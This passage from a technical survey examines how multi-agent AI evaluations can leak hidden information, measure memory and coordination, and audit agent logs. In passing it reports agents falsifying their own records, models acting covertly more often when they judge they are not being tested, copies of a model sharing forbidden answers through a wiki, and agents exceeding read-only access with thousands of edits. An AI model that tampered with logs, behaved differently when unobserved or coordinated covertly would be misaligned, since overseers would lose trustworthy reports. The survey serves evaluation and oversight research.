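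$$P(a \mid \ell, s) = P\big(g(\ell,U)=a \mid \ell, s\big) = P\big(g(\ell,U)=a\big) = P(a \mid \ell)$$

Among runs in which B received exactly the same text, its choice should therefore be unrelated to the correct door. B's action can't contain more information about the door than its log does. *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2025) proves the two lemmas behind this, that neither processing an observation nor adding independent randomness can make a secret easier to guess.

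To run the test, the evaluator groups runs with identical logs and compares B's choices across doors. Suppose A always sends 0 for doors 1 and 2, and B is the agent with the shared folder. Then 400 runs in which B received a 0 would come out roughly like this:

| Correct door | Runs | B opened door 1 | B opened door 2 | B opened door 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90 | 37 | 73 |
| 2 | 200 | 37 | 90 | 73 |

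The two rows should differ only by chance, because B's log was the same in all 400 runs. They are far apart, so B got information about the door from somewhere other than the log. B's overall win rate is only 45%, so the ceiling check would not have detected the leak.

The result depends on several assumptions. The log has to be complete, and a failed test usually means that it isn't. The environment has to draw the door again for each run, because a model that remembers earlier games or has trained on published ones can know the answer without receiving it during the run. The model's sampling must not use the environment's seed, or $U$ and the door could be related. The evaluator also can't discard runs for reasons related to the result. If the harness tends to crash when B opens a wrong door and the evaluator drops those runs, B's choices will be correlated with the correct door in the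 remaining runs even though B learned nothing.

This test can't detect a leak inside the log. With the door-order bug, B's list reveals the door, so all runs with the same list have the same correct door and there is nothing to compare. The test can also miss information that B received outside the log if B didn't act on it.

Grouping works for one bit but not for long conversations, where no two logs are the same. An evaluator could instead send each recorded prompt to the same version of the model again, outside the environment, and measure how often it picks the right answer. If the live agents were right much more often, they probably had information that wasn't in the recorded prompts.

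The ceiling could expose any of the faults in this section, but only if B exploits them often enough to win well over half its games. The other tests differ in what they can find:

| Fault | Paired runs | Classifier | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct door is always first in B's list | Yes | Yes | No |
| The door and the shuffle use the same seed | No | Yes, with enough runs | No |
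| An error text names the correct door | If a script triggers the error | No, it comes after A's bit | No |
| B can open an unlogged file with the answer | No | No | If B uses it |

### Withholding facts on purpose

All of these tests look for information that shouldn't have reached an agent. HiddenBench, the set of group decisions in which each agent holds part of the evidence, instead compares runs to confirm that agents can't solve a task without the facts withheld from them. GPT-4.1 agents voted on each of 200 candidate tasks before any discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with only their own. The benchmark includes the 57 tasks on which they were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own, plus three hand-written tasks and five from earlier studies of human groups.

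The prompts also guard against the door-order problem. They present each agent's facts in random order and state that the order means nothing.

Li and colleagues first tried the design on the three hand-written tasks, with 24 groups of four people and with GPT-4.1. They later ran the full benchmark on 15 models. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, repeated it with 15 models. Ten were from the Qwen and Llama families, which Li and colleagues had also tested, and five were from other families. Babu, Kaur and colleagues also generated their own benchmark about travel planning.

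| Who took part | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models of Li and colleagues, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| 15 models of Babu and colleagues, 65 tasks | 8.3% | 28.5% | 73.1% |
| 12 models, travel benchmark | 25.4% | 49.8% | 36.6% |

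Babu and colleagues count a group as right if its most popular answer is right, while Li and colleagues count individual votes. Counting individual votes raises the 8.3% to 14.5%.

Models are much less accurate with private views than with full information, so the vote before discussion is an easy check for leaks. If a new version of the harness put every fact into every prompt, accuracy before discussion would rise from around 10% or 20% to around 80%. A small rise would be harder to interpret, because a model that distrusted the shared facts could go from 10% to 30% without any leak. The tasks have at least three options, so random guessing would be right up to a third of the time, and models with private views do worse than that only because the shared facts point to a wrong answer.

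The gap is small in the travel benchmark, where agents with all the facts were right 36.6% of the time and agents with only their own facts were right 25.4% of the time. A harness that leaked everything would therefore raise the score before discussion by only about 11 points.

### One model as the filter

GPT-4.1 wrote and selected the tasks, so it may have rejected good tasks that only a stronger model can solve, or kept tasks that another model can solve from one agent's facts. The results show little sign of the second problem. None of the first 15 models averaged above 21.7% before discussion. In the repeat by Babu and colleagues, the highest group score before discussion was 15.9%, from a very small Qwen model that scored only 35.9% with all the facts. The first problem is harder to judge because nobody has reported how other models do on the 143 rejected tasks.

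The threshold is also weaker than Li and colleagues suggest, because the 20% limit applies to the average over the agents. Passing it doesn't confirm, as they say it does, that no agent can succeed without pooling information. A task would still pass if one agent in a group of four were right 80% of the time from its own clue and the other three were never right. In a group of five, one agent could be right every time if the others never were. Applying the limit to each agent separately would fix this, and it can be done with the existing votes.

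The filter also tests only two conditions, one agent's facts and all the facts. GPT-4.1's instructions for writing tasks require every private fact to matter, so that removing any one leaves the answer uncertain. The filter can't confirm this, since a task that needs only two of the four private facts would also pass. An evaluator could check by withholding one private fact at a time.

Unlike the 50% ceiling in the four-door game, the score with all the facts is a reference point that a group may exceed without a leak. Babu and colleagues added a controller, software that picks who speaks next and what kind of message to ask for. With simple rules, it brought the groups to 84.3%, above the 73.1% for agents that had every fact but didn't talk. Li and colleagues also raised GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80.0% on 18 of the tasks by having agents share one or two facts each and question the leading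 option before they voted. A group that beats the full-information score may have discussed the evidence well, so the evaluator would need one of the other tests before suspecting a leak.

Finally, a filter of this kind measures what GPT-4.1 does when it first sees a task, but the image benchmarks showed how much a model can gain by learning a test's patterns. HiddenBench has an obvious one, because the shared facts in every task are meant to favour a wrong option. A model that had learned this could reject the option that looks best and guess among the others. With three options, it would be right half the time without any information from the other agents. To find out how easily a model learns this pattern, an evaluator could train one on some of the tasks, with only a single agent's facts, and test it on the rest.

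## Shortcuts that need no leak

A model that had learned to reject the best-looking option in HiddenBench would beat random guessing without receiving any information it shouldn't. Its observation log would show no leak, because the flaw is in the task and not in how the software delivers information. Even an evaluation that hides its facts perfectly may therefore not test whether agents can reason about them.

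The four-door game could also have shortcuts like these. The hidden fact might be irrelevant, because every door gives the same reward. It might be predictable, because the correct door moves from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 over successive rounds and B only has to count. Or the designer might have chosen to show B something that implies the answer, such as a floor plan on which only one door leads anywhere. The counting version would pass a paired-run test, since changing the correct door by hand changes nothing in B's log.

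Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice, and the second agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observations. They proposed this definition after finding that a popular benchmark mostly failed to meet it.

### StarCraft battles without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battle scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent is a small neural network that learns by trial and error. It controls one soldier, sees only its surroundings, and fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle in most scenarios, which looked like good teamwork under partial information.

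Ellis and colleagues trained "open-loop" policies, which received only the agent's identity and the current time step and so couldn't react to events in the battle. But if a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and agents can follow it without observing anything.

On four maps, open-loop policies trained with a standard algorithm called MAPPO won as often as policies with the usual observations. They did worse on most other maps, sometimes much worse, but at least one of MAPPO and a second algorithm, QMIX, produced a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. In another experiment, the researchers hid every feature of the battle and tried to reproduce a trained QMIX network's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle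 and peaked at about 15%.

The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the types of soldier on each team and their starting positions. It also gives each type its true sight range and its true attack range, with a minimum attack range of 2. Open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where MAPPO and QMIX often won.

Random starts make a battle unpredictable, but they don't force agents to depend on each other's information. Soldiers start close to the enemy and can see farther than they can shoot, so each one can find a target alone. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an optional challenge in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. Every other agent has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle, and the recommended value is 0.

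At first, $p=0$ was barely harder than $p=1$. The environment gave agents a list of legal actions, which included attacking an enemy only if that enemy was in range. An agent could infer from the list which enemies it could shoot, even those it couldn't see. After Ellis and colleagues removed the list and used six soldiers against five, teams came close to solving some of the maps at $p=1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p=0$.

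Later work suggests that SMACv2 without this challenge still hides less than its designers intended. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the sight range from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03. They concluded that the nearby view already contains enough information, and made a harder version by removing the enemies' types and hit points from the observations. But the small drop could also mean that MAPPO had never learned to use the more distant information, and a better algorithm's win rate might fall further.

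### Measuring the use of memory

Tessera and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 37 scenarios from seven groups of tasks. They compared two kinds of policy. A feed-forward policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, while a recurrent policy also carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. They trained each kind ten times per scenario, using MAPPO and a related algorithm, IPPO, and paired runs that had the same seed, environment and algorithm. The memory gap for a pair is

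$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

where $J$ is the average total reward in test games, $\pi_{\text{RNN}}$ is the recurrent policy and $\pi_{\text{FF}}$ the feed-forward one. The researchers count memory as beneficial if the gaps are reliably positive in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and if the recurrent policy's actions also depend on its history.

They measure this dependence with conditional mutual information. $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, for someone who already knows $Z$. History–action relevance is

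$$\text{HAR} = I(H_t^i;\, A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$$

Here $H_t^i$ is agent $i$'s history at time $t$, $A_t^i$ is its action and $O_t^i$ is its current observation. HAR measures how much better someone could predict the agent's action from its history and current observation than from the observation alone. Dividing this improvement by the uncertainty about the action that remains given the observation yields a score from 0 to 1.

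Suppose A's bit appears on B's screen at step 2 and is gone at step 3, when B opens door 1 if the bit was 0 and door 3 if it was 1. The screen at step 3 is always the same, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about B's choice. The history removes that uncertainty, so HAR is 1 bit, the maximum possible here. If the environment displays the bit again at step 3, HAR falls to 0 and B needs no memory.

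A second measure, private information flow, concerns two agents:

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(L_t^i;\; A_t^j \mid L_t^j)$$

Here $L_t^i$ is agent $i$'s record at time $t$, which contains its past observations and actions and its current observation. PIF measures how much agent $i$'s record helps predict agent $j$'s action when $j$'s own record is already known. PIF also has a version scaled from 0 to 1.

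Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffle each agent's actions within each game, recompute the measures, and count a result only if the original value exceeds the average of the shuffled values. For each scenario, they take the highest value across all agents and training set-ups.

| Group of tasks | What the agents do | Scenarios where memory helped | Scenarios with PIF above the baseline |
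|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Move particles to targets, in some tasks with messages | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, V1 maps | Fight StarCraft-style battles from the original benchmark | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, V2 maps | Fight randomised battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Control different parts of one robot's body | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Play a card game, seeing everyone's cards but their own | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
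| Overcooked V1 | Cook together in a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cook together with limited views | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| All | | 16 of 37 (43%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |

HAR exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, so the policies' actions appeared to depend on the past in every one. But memory brought no reliable gain in 21 of them, and Tessera and colleagues conclude that only 43% of the scenarios need memory for high returns. The other two tests checked for coordination. Agents' simultaneous actions were related in 24 scenarios, and one agent's past helped predict another's next action in 30. MPE was the only group in which every scenario passed all four tests.

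Under the rules for PIF, a negative result is more convincing than a positive one. A value counts as positive if it beats the average of the shuffled values, which can easily happen by chance, and every extra agent or training set-up adds another chance. This weakens the researchers' best evidence for the measure, which is that the share of Overcooked layouts with a positive result rose from 20% in V1 to 82% in V2, as V2's designers intended. They used only IPPO for V1, so V2 had twice as many set-ups that could produce a positive result. The share was 67% for both sets of StarCraft-style maps, which suggests that randomising the battles did not increase private information flow, but there were only three V2 maps.

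A positive memory gap doesn't prove that agents reason about hidden facts either. Memory helped on every SMAX map, including versions of 2s3z and 3s5z, two original maps on which Ellis and colleagues' open-loop policies had done as well as informed ones. SMAX is a separate implementation, so the results needn't agree. But a recurrent network can also use its memory only to count time steps, which was all an open-loop policy needed. An evaluator could rule this out by giving the memoryless policy the time step too.

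### Two tasks with different bottlenecks

Two MPE tasks show how much depends on what agents see at each step. In Simple Reference, both agents move, and each knows the other's goal. They can communicate at every step over a ten-dimensional channel, so goal information is always available and they have little reason to remember it. In Speaker-Listener, which resembles the four-door game, the listener learns about the goal only from the speaker, over a three-dimensional channel.

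Tessera and colleagues trained the same recurrent networks with MAPPO on both tasks. In Simple Reference, HAR fell during training to about 0.06, and private information flow and the influence of one agent's past on the other stayed low. In Speaker-Listener, HAR rose to about 0.10, and the influence of one agent's past on the other exceeded 0.15, the highest value among the three MPE tasks. The listener's behaviour depended more on what the speaker had sent than on its own memory.

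Memory improved the score by 6.50 in Simple Reference and 14.84 in Speaker-Listener, although the two reward scales may not be comparable. Simple Reference therefore involves some partial observability, but it is a poor test of whether agents can retain information or pass it through a bottleneck, because the environment keeps supplying what they need.

### Why private information flow does not detect leaks

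PIF resembles a leak detector in that it measures whether one agent's private information helps predict what another agent does. With complete records, it should be zero in any game without a side channel, even one that depends entirely on private information. As in the conditional-independence test, once the onlooker has $j$'s full record, nothing in $i$'s record can improve the prediction of what $j$ does.

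The published values are above zero because the records are approximate. Tessera and colleagues represent an agent's past by the internal state of its recurrent network or, for a memoryless policy, by a short window of recent steps, and their estimator becomes biased when histories are long. Agent $i$'s record may supply some of the information that these representations leave out of $j$'s record.

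In the version of the four-door game where A's bit disappears from the screen, B always opens door 1 after a 0 and door 3 after a 1. If B's record contains the bit, PIF from A to B is 0. If the record covers only the current step, it lacks the bit, and the number of the correct door, which A knows, perfectly predicts B's choice. PIF is then 1 bit out of a possible 1, even though B has received only what the rules allow.

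The memoryless policies indicate roughly how large the error is. Their actions depend only on the current observation, so their exact HAR and PIF should both be zero. On the StarCraft-style map 3s5z, the estimated HAR and PIF were 0.07 and 0.06 for memoryless policies trained with IPPO, and 0.05 and 0.08 for recurrent policies trained with MAPPO. The shuffled baseline should remove some of this bias, but Tessera and colleagues advise caution with borderline values.

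PIF could also be positive if B had read the answer in an unlogged file, and an evaluator with an incomplete record couldn't tell that this had happened. If the harness had put the answer into B's own observation, PIF would not reveal it, because the formula treats everything in that observation as already known. A high value may be a rough sign that private information is reaching other agents, but it can't show whether the information took a permitted route.

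### Changing the information instead of the agent

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies what the agent can see. In the paper, an environment is "memory improvable" if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, with other factors roughly equal. A performance gap shows that the missing information is valuable. If there is no gap, either the information hardly matters or something else is holding both agents back.

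Their example is a one-player version of Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. At the lowest level of observability, it learns only whether its last shot hit. At the next, it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is what a player with a perfect memory would know. At the highest, it also sees where the ships are.

The middle level is the fairest target for an agent with memory. Even a perfect player can't match one who sees the ships, so the gap between the lowest and highest levels overstates what memory could achieve. An evaluator could test language models at the same three levels by giving an agent only its latest observation, then an accurate list of all its earlier ones, then the hidden state, and comparing the scores.

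The condition "other factors roughly equal" is hard to meet. In simulated robot tasks with some measurements hidden, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents often beat memoryless agents that could see everything, for example when the recurrent agents controlled a four-legged "Ant" from positions alone. The memoryless agents had all the information, so the type of network must have mattered too. Wider networks also improved scores, as did running more copies of the environment in parallel, even with the total amount of experience fixed. A paired comparison of recurrent and feed-forward policies, like the one across the 37 scenarios, can therefore mix the value of memory with the effects of network design.

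Tao and colleagues then assembled a benchmark in which extra information did raise the score. In it, three kinds of agent with memory each scored between the less informed and better informed agents. Tao and colleagues left multi-agent games to other benchmarks. The filter that selected HiddenBench's tasks applies a similar idea to groups.

### When agents agree on a habit

Agents that train together can also avoid reasoning about each other by becoming predictable. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a "Prediction Game" meant to force agents to model each other. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

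The researchers also trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even the time step. These did almost as well as the others, because every agent had settled into a simple pattern that the rest could learn. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycle through the actions at a fixed pace:

| Policy | Score with the agents it trained with | Score with two fixed programs |
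|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

In a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents alongside the fixed programs from the start. Each program began every game at a random point in its cycle, so agents had to work out where in the cycle it was. Recurrent policies learned to do this, memoryless ones did worse, and blind ones failed.

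Tessera and colleagues argue from this that the networks were capable of the intended reasoning all along, and that the benchmarks are at fault for not requiring it. An agent that sees only part of the state is supposed to reconstruct the rest from memory, but they argue that agents often succeed through shared habits instead. They call for tasks that agents can solve only by using their observations and remembering what other agents have done.

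The experiment supports the claim about the networks, but whether their strategy counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Choosing a predictable action is a good solution to the Prediction Game as written, and a real team might do the same. This is a problem only if someone cites the score as evidence that the agents can model a stranger.

Swapping partners is a useful check for such habits, but a drop in score doesn't always mean that agents relied on one. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Button Game" in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always tells Bob which animal Alice saw, so they have nothing to agree on. Bobs trained with one Alice still failed with others, because they had never seen the bulbs that other Alices lit.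 A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all the Alices.

The same problem affected the original Overcooked, a cooking game long used to test coordination with new partners. Gessler and colleagues let agents start training games from situations that arise with other partners, without training them with those partners. The gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to 8 in a layout called Forced Coordination, and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Much of the apparent coordination problem was therefore inexperience with unusual positions. The redesigned game limits each agent's view, shows the recipe only in certain places and adds randomness, so that agents sometimes have to learn from what their partner does.

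### Does the result describe the task or the training?

All the findings about memory come from policies trained by particular methods. If recurrent policies do no better than memoryless ones, the task may not need memory, or the training may have failed to make use of it. In Hanabi, the 2025 paper *Remembering the Markov Property* found that both kinds of policy scored nearly the same and concluded that agents can solve the game with no notion of history. In the 2026 study, Tessera and colleagues again found no reliable gap, but they now attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make use of recurrent networks.

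Their general reply to the objection is that they chose to measure learned behaviour. They define every measure over the games that trained policies play because they want to know what widely used methods learn on these benchmarks, and they accept that a stronger or weaker algorithm might give different results for the same scenario. This is a fair answer if the question is whether published scores reflect the intended reasoning, but it doesn't justify saying that a task can never test memory.

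A successful shortcut is better evidence about the task than a tie between two mediocre policies. If a policy that sees only the time step wins nearly every battle, a player can win nearly every battle without observing it, however anyone found that policy. In nine of the 11 Overcooked V2 layouts, the recurrent policies had a lower median score than the memoryless ones. A recurrent network could in principle ignore its memory and do just as well, so training must have been at least part of the problem.

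Results from newer methods strengthen the objection. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write policies as computer programs, test them in games against copies of themselves, and revise them. Each player had only its own observations and a private memory. On all six Overcooked V2 layouts tested, programs written in separate runs of the same model worked together better than networks trained with any of the earlier methods. The best programs also beat the best of those networks on four of the six layouts when each played with copies of itself, which is closer to how the 37-scenario study measured success.

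The difference was even larger in Yokai, a cooperative card game. In a nine-card version with imperfect memory, an established training method called Other-Play scored 0, while the programs averaged 4.9 to 7.1 with copies of themselves and 4.3 to 6.9 with programs from other runs. An evaluator who compared policies with and without memory using only methods that score 0 would have found no gap, and the game would have appeared not to need memory.

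Programs would also allow a cleaner comparison. An evaluator could ask the same model to write one set of policies with a private memory and another without, and give both sets the time step. This would avoid the problem that recurrent networks are harder to train than feed-forward ones. A large gap in performance would be good evidence that the task rewards memory, but a small gap wouldn't rule out a better program.

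## Does a clean log show that a score was earned?

Suppose B wins 48 of 100 four-door games, and its log for every game contains only the instructions and one bit. The natural conclusion is that the pair earned the score, in the sense that B learned about the door only from A's bit. That conclusion rests on five premises:

| Premise | How it could fail in the four-door game | Controls that support it |
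|---|---|---|
| The log is complete | B reads the answer in a file that the log doesn't cover | Logging at the last point before the model, records of file and network access, the conditional-independence test |
| The log is true | B edits its own log | A logger outside the sandbox, hashes stored elsewhere |
| The visibility rules are right | The rules let B see a floor plan that gives away the door | The paired-run test, a classifier trained on the logs |
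| B brought no knowledge of the hidden state | The doors come from a list that B saw in training | Fresh random draws, private test material |
| The audit would notice a leak in the log | The answer appears in words that the search doesn't cover | Replay against the rules, a fixed message format, measured detection rates |

The conclusion is unsupported if any of the five premises is false. Even if all five are true, the task may still have a shortcut that works without a leak.

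### What a complete log includes

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game in which two models try to destroy each other's base on a partly hidden grid. Fifteen models played 54 matches. Each match has a public replay showing both players' actions, their messages and the squares each player could see, which is more than most benchmarks publish.

Even so, the public record omits some of what happened. The replays leave out two pauses, when the engine stopped a match and restarted the turn because a model's request had failed three times. A more important omission is the original prompt. The paper prints a cleaned-up version, but the models in the 54 matches received an earlier one that also advised them to scout early with a drone and push tanks into enemy territory. Ricci discloses this and warns that the advice may have increased scouting and tank production. A log of the exact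 text delivered would have shown what each model was told.

A complete log also includes the parts of a prompt that contain no facts about the game. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, lists cues that may tell a model whether it is in a test or in real use: the structure of the prompt, its formatting, the available tools, and whether anything carries over from earlier sessions. The paper also derives a limit on how much such cues could matter:

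$$\left|\,\text{loss}_{\text{test}} - \text{loss}_{\text{real}}\,\right| \;\le\; L_{\max}\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

$R$ is the setting (test or real use), $Z$ is everything the agent observes, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the observations carry about the setting, in nats (0.69 nats make one bit). The formula assumes that both settings are equally likely beforehand and that the same action leads to the same loss in each.

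The limit is loose even when the cues are faint. Suppose the loss is 1 if a model breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. If the cues carry 0.02 nats of information, or about 0.03 bits, the rates of rule-breaking in tests and in real use can differ by up to 0.2. A model that broke the rule in 5% of tests might therefore break it in 25% of real uses. The formula only limits how far behaviour could diverge, and a model may ignore the cues entirely.

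B can't work out which door is correct just by recognising a test, so recognition can't explain a high score in the four-door game. Recognition matters more in a test of secret-keeping, where an agent may be more careful if it suspects someone is checking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo as direct evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

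If the logs contain the cues that distinguish test prompts from real ones, an evaluator can train a classifier to tell the two apart. Success shows that the cues are there, but failure is weaker evidence that they are absent. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that it was hard to read from their internal activations whether they were in a test or in real use, and this reduced three kinds of misbehaviour that depended on the setting. But in one run with a Qwen model, the classifier reading those activations fell to chance at about half the training pressure needed to change the behaviour, so the behaviour could still depend on the setting when the classifier no longer detected it.

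### Whether the record is true

METR found that agents may falsify records, so the programs that check for tampering need as much protection as the logger. Zarov and colleagues considered hashing these programs, but rejected the idea because other programs in the same sandbox would have computed the hashes. They relied instead on a record of tool calls kept outside the sandbox, which would show any attempt to replace a system program.

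Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. The raw replays of *Age of LLM* contain 92 nuclear launches, although the models ordered only 46, because the software saves an extra frame to display each explosion. Ricci corrects for this. A similar fault in an observation log would make one message look like two, and the evaluator would need the stored request to tell whether the model had received it twice.

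### Rules that allow too much

Replay compares the log with the visibility rules, so it can't find a mistake in the rules themselves. *Age of LLM* may contain such a mistake. A player isn't supposed to know where the enemy's resource deposits are until it scouts them, but the engine mirrors the two halves of the map so that neither side has an advantage. The prompt doesn't mention the symmetry, but a model that guessed the map was symmetric could work out the enemy's deposits from its own, at least at the start of a match, and its log would still show only squares it was allowed to see.

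The paired-run test would expose the problem, because an evaluator who tried to change only the hidden half of the map would find that the generator changed the visible half too. Removing the symmetry is a judgement call, since uneven maps could favour one player. But Ricci's paper describes the symmetry, so models trained on the paper will no longer have to guess that the maps are symmetric.

An auditor also has to check each match against the rules in force when it was played. Eighteen of the 54 matches used versions before 0.11.0, in which the game never revealed enemy deposits, even to a unit standing next to one. An auditor who applied the current rules to those matches would report observations as missing when the engine had correctly withheld them.

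### What the agent already knew

A log starts with the first thing an agent receives, so it can give only indirect evidence of what the model learned in training. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents betting on past cricket matches won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market. The researchers call this result "consistent with hindsight from pre-training", meaning that the model may have read the results of some of these matches.

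Skill could also explain the difference, and so could luck if there were few bets. Over 500 independent bets, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points, slightly more than the gap. An evaluator could separate memory from skill by comparing bets on matches played before and after the end of the model's training data. An evaluator could also disguise historical data. For a simulator of catastrophe insurance, Zarov and colleagues slightly altered past storms so that agents couldn't identify the season.

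Sometimes a log does show signs of prior knowledge, when the agent uses a fact that appears nowhere earlier in it. Mohl and colleagues found a case in a hacking benchmark, where a model apparently recalled a program's secret key from its training data. Two automated scanners detected this, but neither their output nor the human review settled whether it was a violation, because the key was public and a real attacker could have known it too. In a test of whether one agent can get a fact from another, recalling the fact from training data would clearly be a violation.

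To guard against memorised answers in *Age of LLM*, Ricci keeps the engine's source code private, draws a new map for each match, varies the opponents, and carries no memory over from one match to the next. Together these precautions block the most direct route, memorising particular positions. Ricci accepts that general knowledge of strategy games may still help, which is no problem if the evaluator wants to measure strategy.

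An opponent's decisions can still be predictable on a fresh map. A player's stock of uranium, which it needs for a nuclear launch, is secret. But all 46 launches came between turns 16 and 23, so a model trained on the public replays could predict roughly when one would come. Keeping the engine private also has a drawback, because outsiders must ask Ricci for access before they can check that the code follows the visibility rules.

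### Copies that make the same choices

Two copies of one model share their training, so they can sometimes coordinate without exchanging anything. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. They answered in pairs without communicating, and some pairs had an incentive to give the same answer while others had an incentive to give different ones.

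| Incentive | Two copies of one model agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| To match | 72% | 31% |
| To differ | 27% | 4% |

The second row is more worrying for an evaluator, because the copies often made the same choice even when they were trying not to. A model's copy may therefore be able to guess a secret that the model chose. Suppose the harness asks a model to pick the correct door, and the model picks door 3 in 70% of games and each other door in 10%. If B is a copy that names the door it would have picked, the two choices match in 52% of games. That is above the 50% ceiling, even though B hasn't received any message.

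The conditional-independence test wouldn't detect this. B's choice is unrelated to the correct door in any particular game, because both come from separate draws with the same bias. Counting how often each door is correct would reveal the problem, and choosing the correct door with a random number generator would remove it.

Random draws don't remove another kind of shared habit. A and B need a code, such as 0 for the first two doors and 1 for the others, and two copies of a model may choose the same one because it seems obvious to both. Their score would be legitimate, but it wouldn't show that A can communicate with a different model. To test that, the evaluator has to run B on a different model. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, whatever the incentive. Telling models that they faced an identical copy or a person made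 little difference.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied the same tendency in larger groups. Copies of a model took a quiz, each with only some of the answers in its private notes. The answers were random numbers, so the copies couldn't know them from training, and the rules forbade sharing. All copies could reach a common wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, and the prompt didn't mention that the other players were copies. Even so, copies that lacked an answer found and used another copy's note 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% of the time in groups of 128, averaged over five models.

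The copies met on the wiki because the same places stood out to them. Game theorists call this a Schelling point problem, in which people who can't communicate settle on whatever choice seems obvious. When the researchers mixed two models, copies of each tended to find other copies of the same model, and the mixed group shared fewer answers than the weighted average of the two separate groups. A complete observation log would record the answer arriving from the wiki, but not how the copies had settled on a meeting place, because they did so without communicating.

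A test with a few copies may also be a poor guide to a system with many. Results from pairs predicted the results for groups of up to 16 with a median error of 2 percentage points. But in groups of 32 or more, four of the five models shared more than predicted, partly because copies reacted to what others had already written. Besides the incident that METR investigated, Tan and colleagues cite a report of another real case, in which agents that were supposed to have read-only access to the internet made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki.

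### How much an audit misses

Even a complete and true log is useful only if a person or program would recognise a leak in it. Mohl and colleagues measured how well models do this. Two models searched 1,081 transcripts for signs that an agent had obtained the answer, and people checked 333 of them. GPT-5.4 flagged an estimated 70% of the cases people confirmed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share to 75%, but it also meant flagging about 20% of the clean transcripts.

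If 5% of 1,000 transcripts contained a violation, the combined search would produce about 38 correct flags and 190 false ones. People would have to read all 228 flagged transcripts and would still miss about 12 violations.

The same figures determine how much reassurance a clean sample gives. Suppose a fraction $r$ of transcripts contains a violation and the reviewer catches a share $s$ of those. The chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen transcripts is

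$$(1 - rs)^n$$

Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of violations and scanners 50%. To rule out a violation rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 75 clean transcripts read by people or 120 read by a scanner. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 370 read by people or 600 read by a scanner. These numbers hold only if the transcripts are independent, and they cover only violations that leave a trace in the transcript.

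*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested the use of a model to audit agents while they worked. The agents carried out 389 office tasks using services such as email and chat. As an agent read messages and documents, the auditing model listed the private facts in them, then checked each outgoing message against that list. In the best version, the share of tasks with a disclosure fell from 46.8% to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness on average.

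However, 47.7% of the protected facts were missing from the inventory. More than half of these omissions were harmless because the agents never opened the records that contained the facts. Agents had read the rest, about 22% of all protected facts, but the auditor had failed to list them. These made up 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read, and the check on outgoing messages could not protect them.

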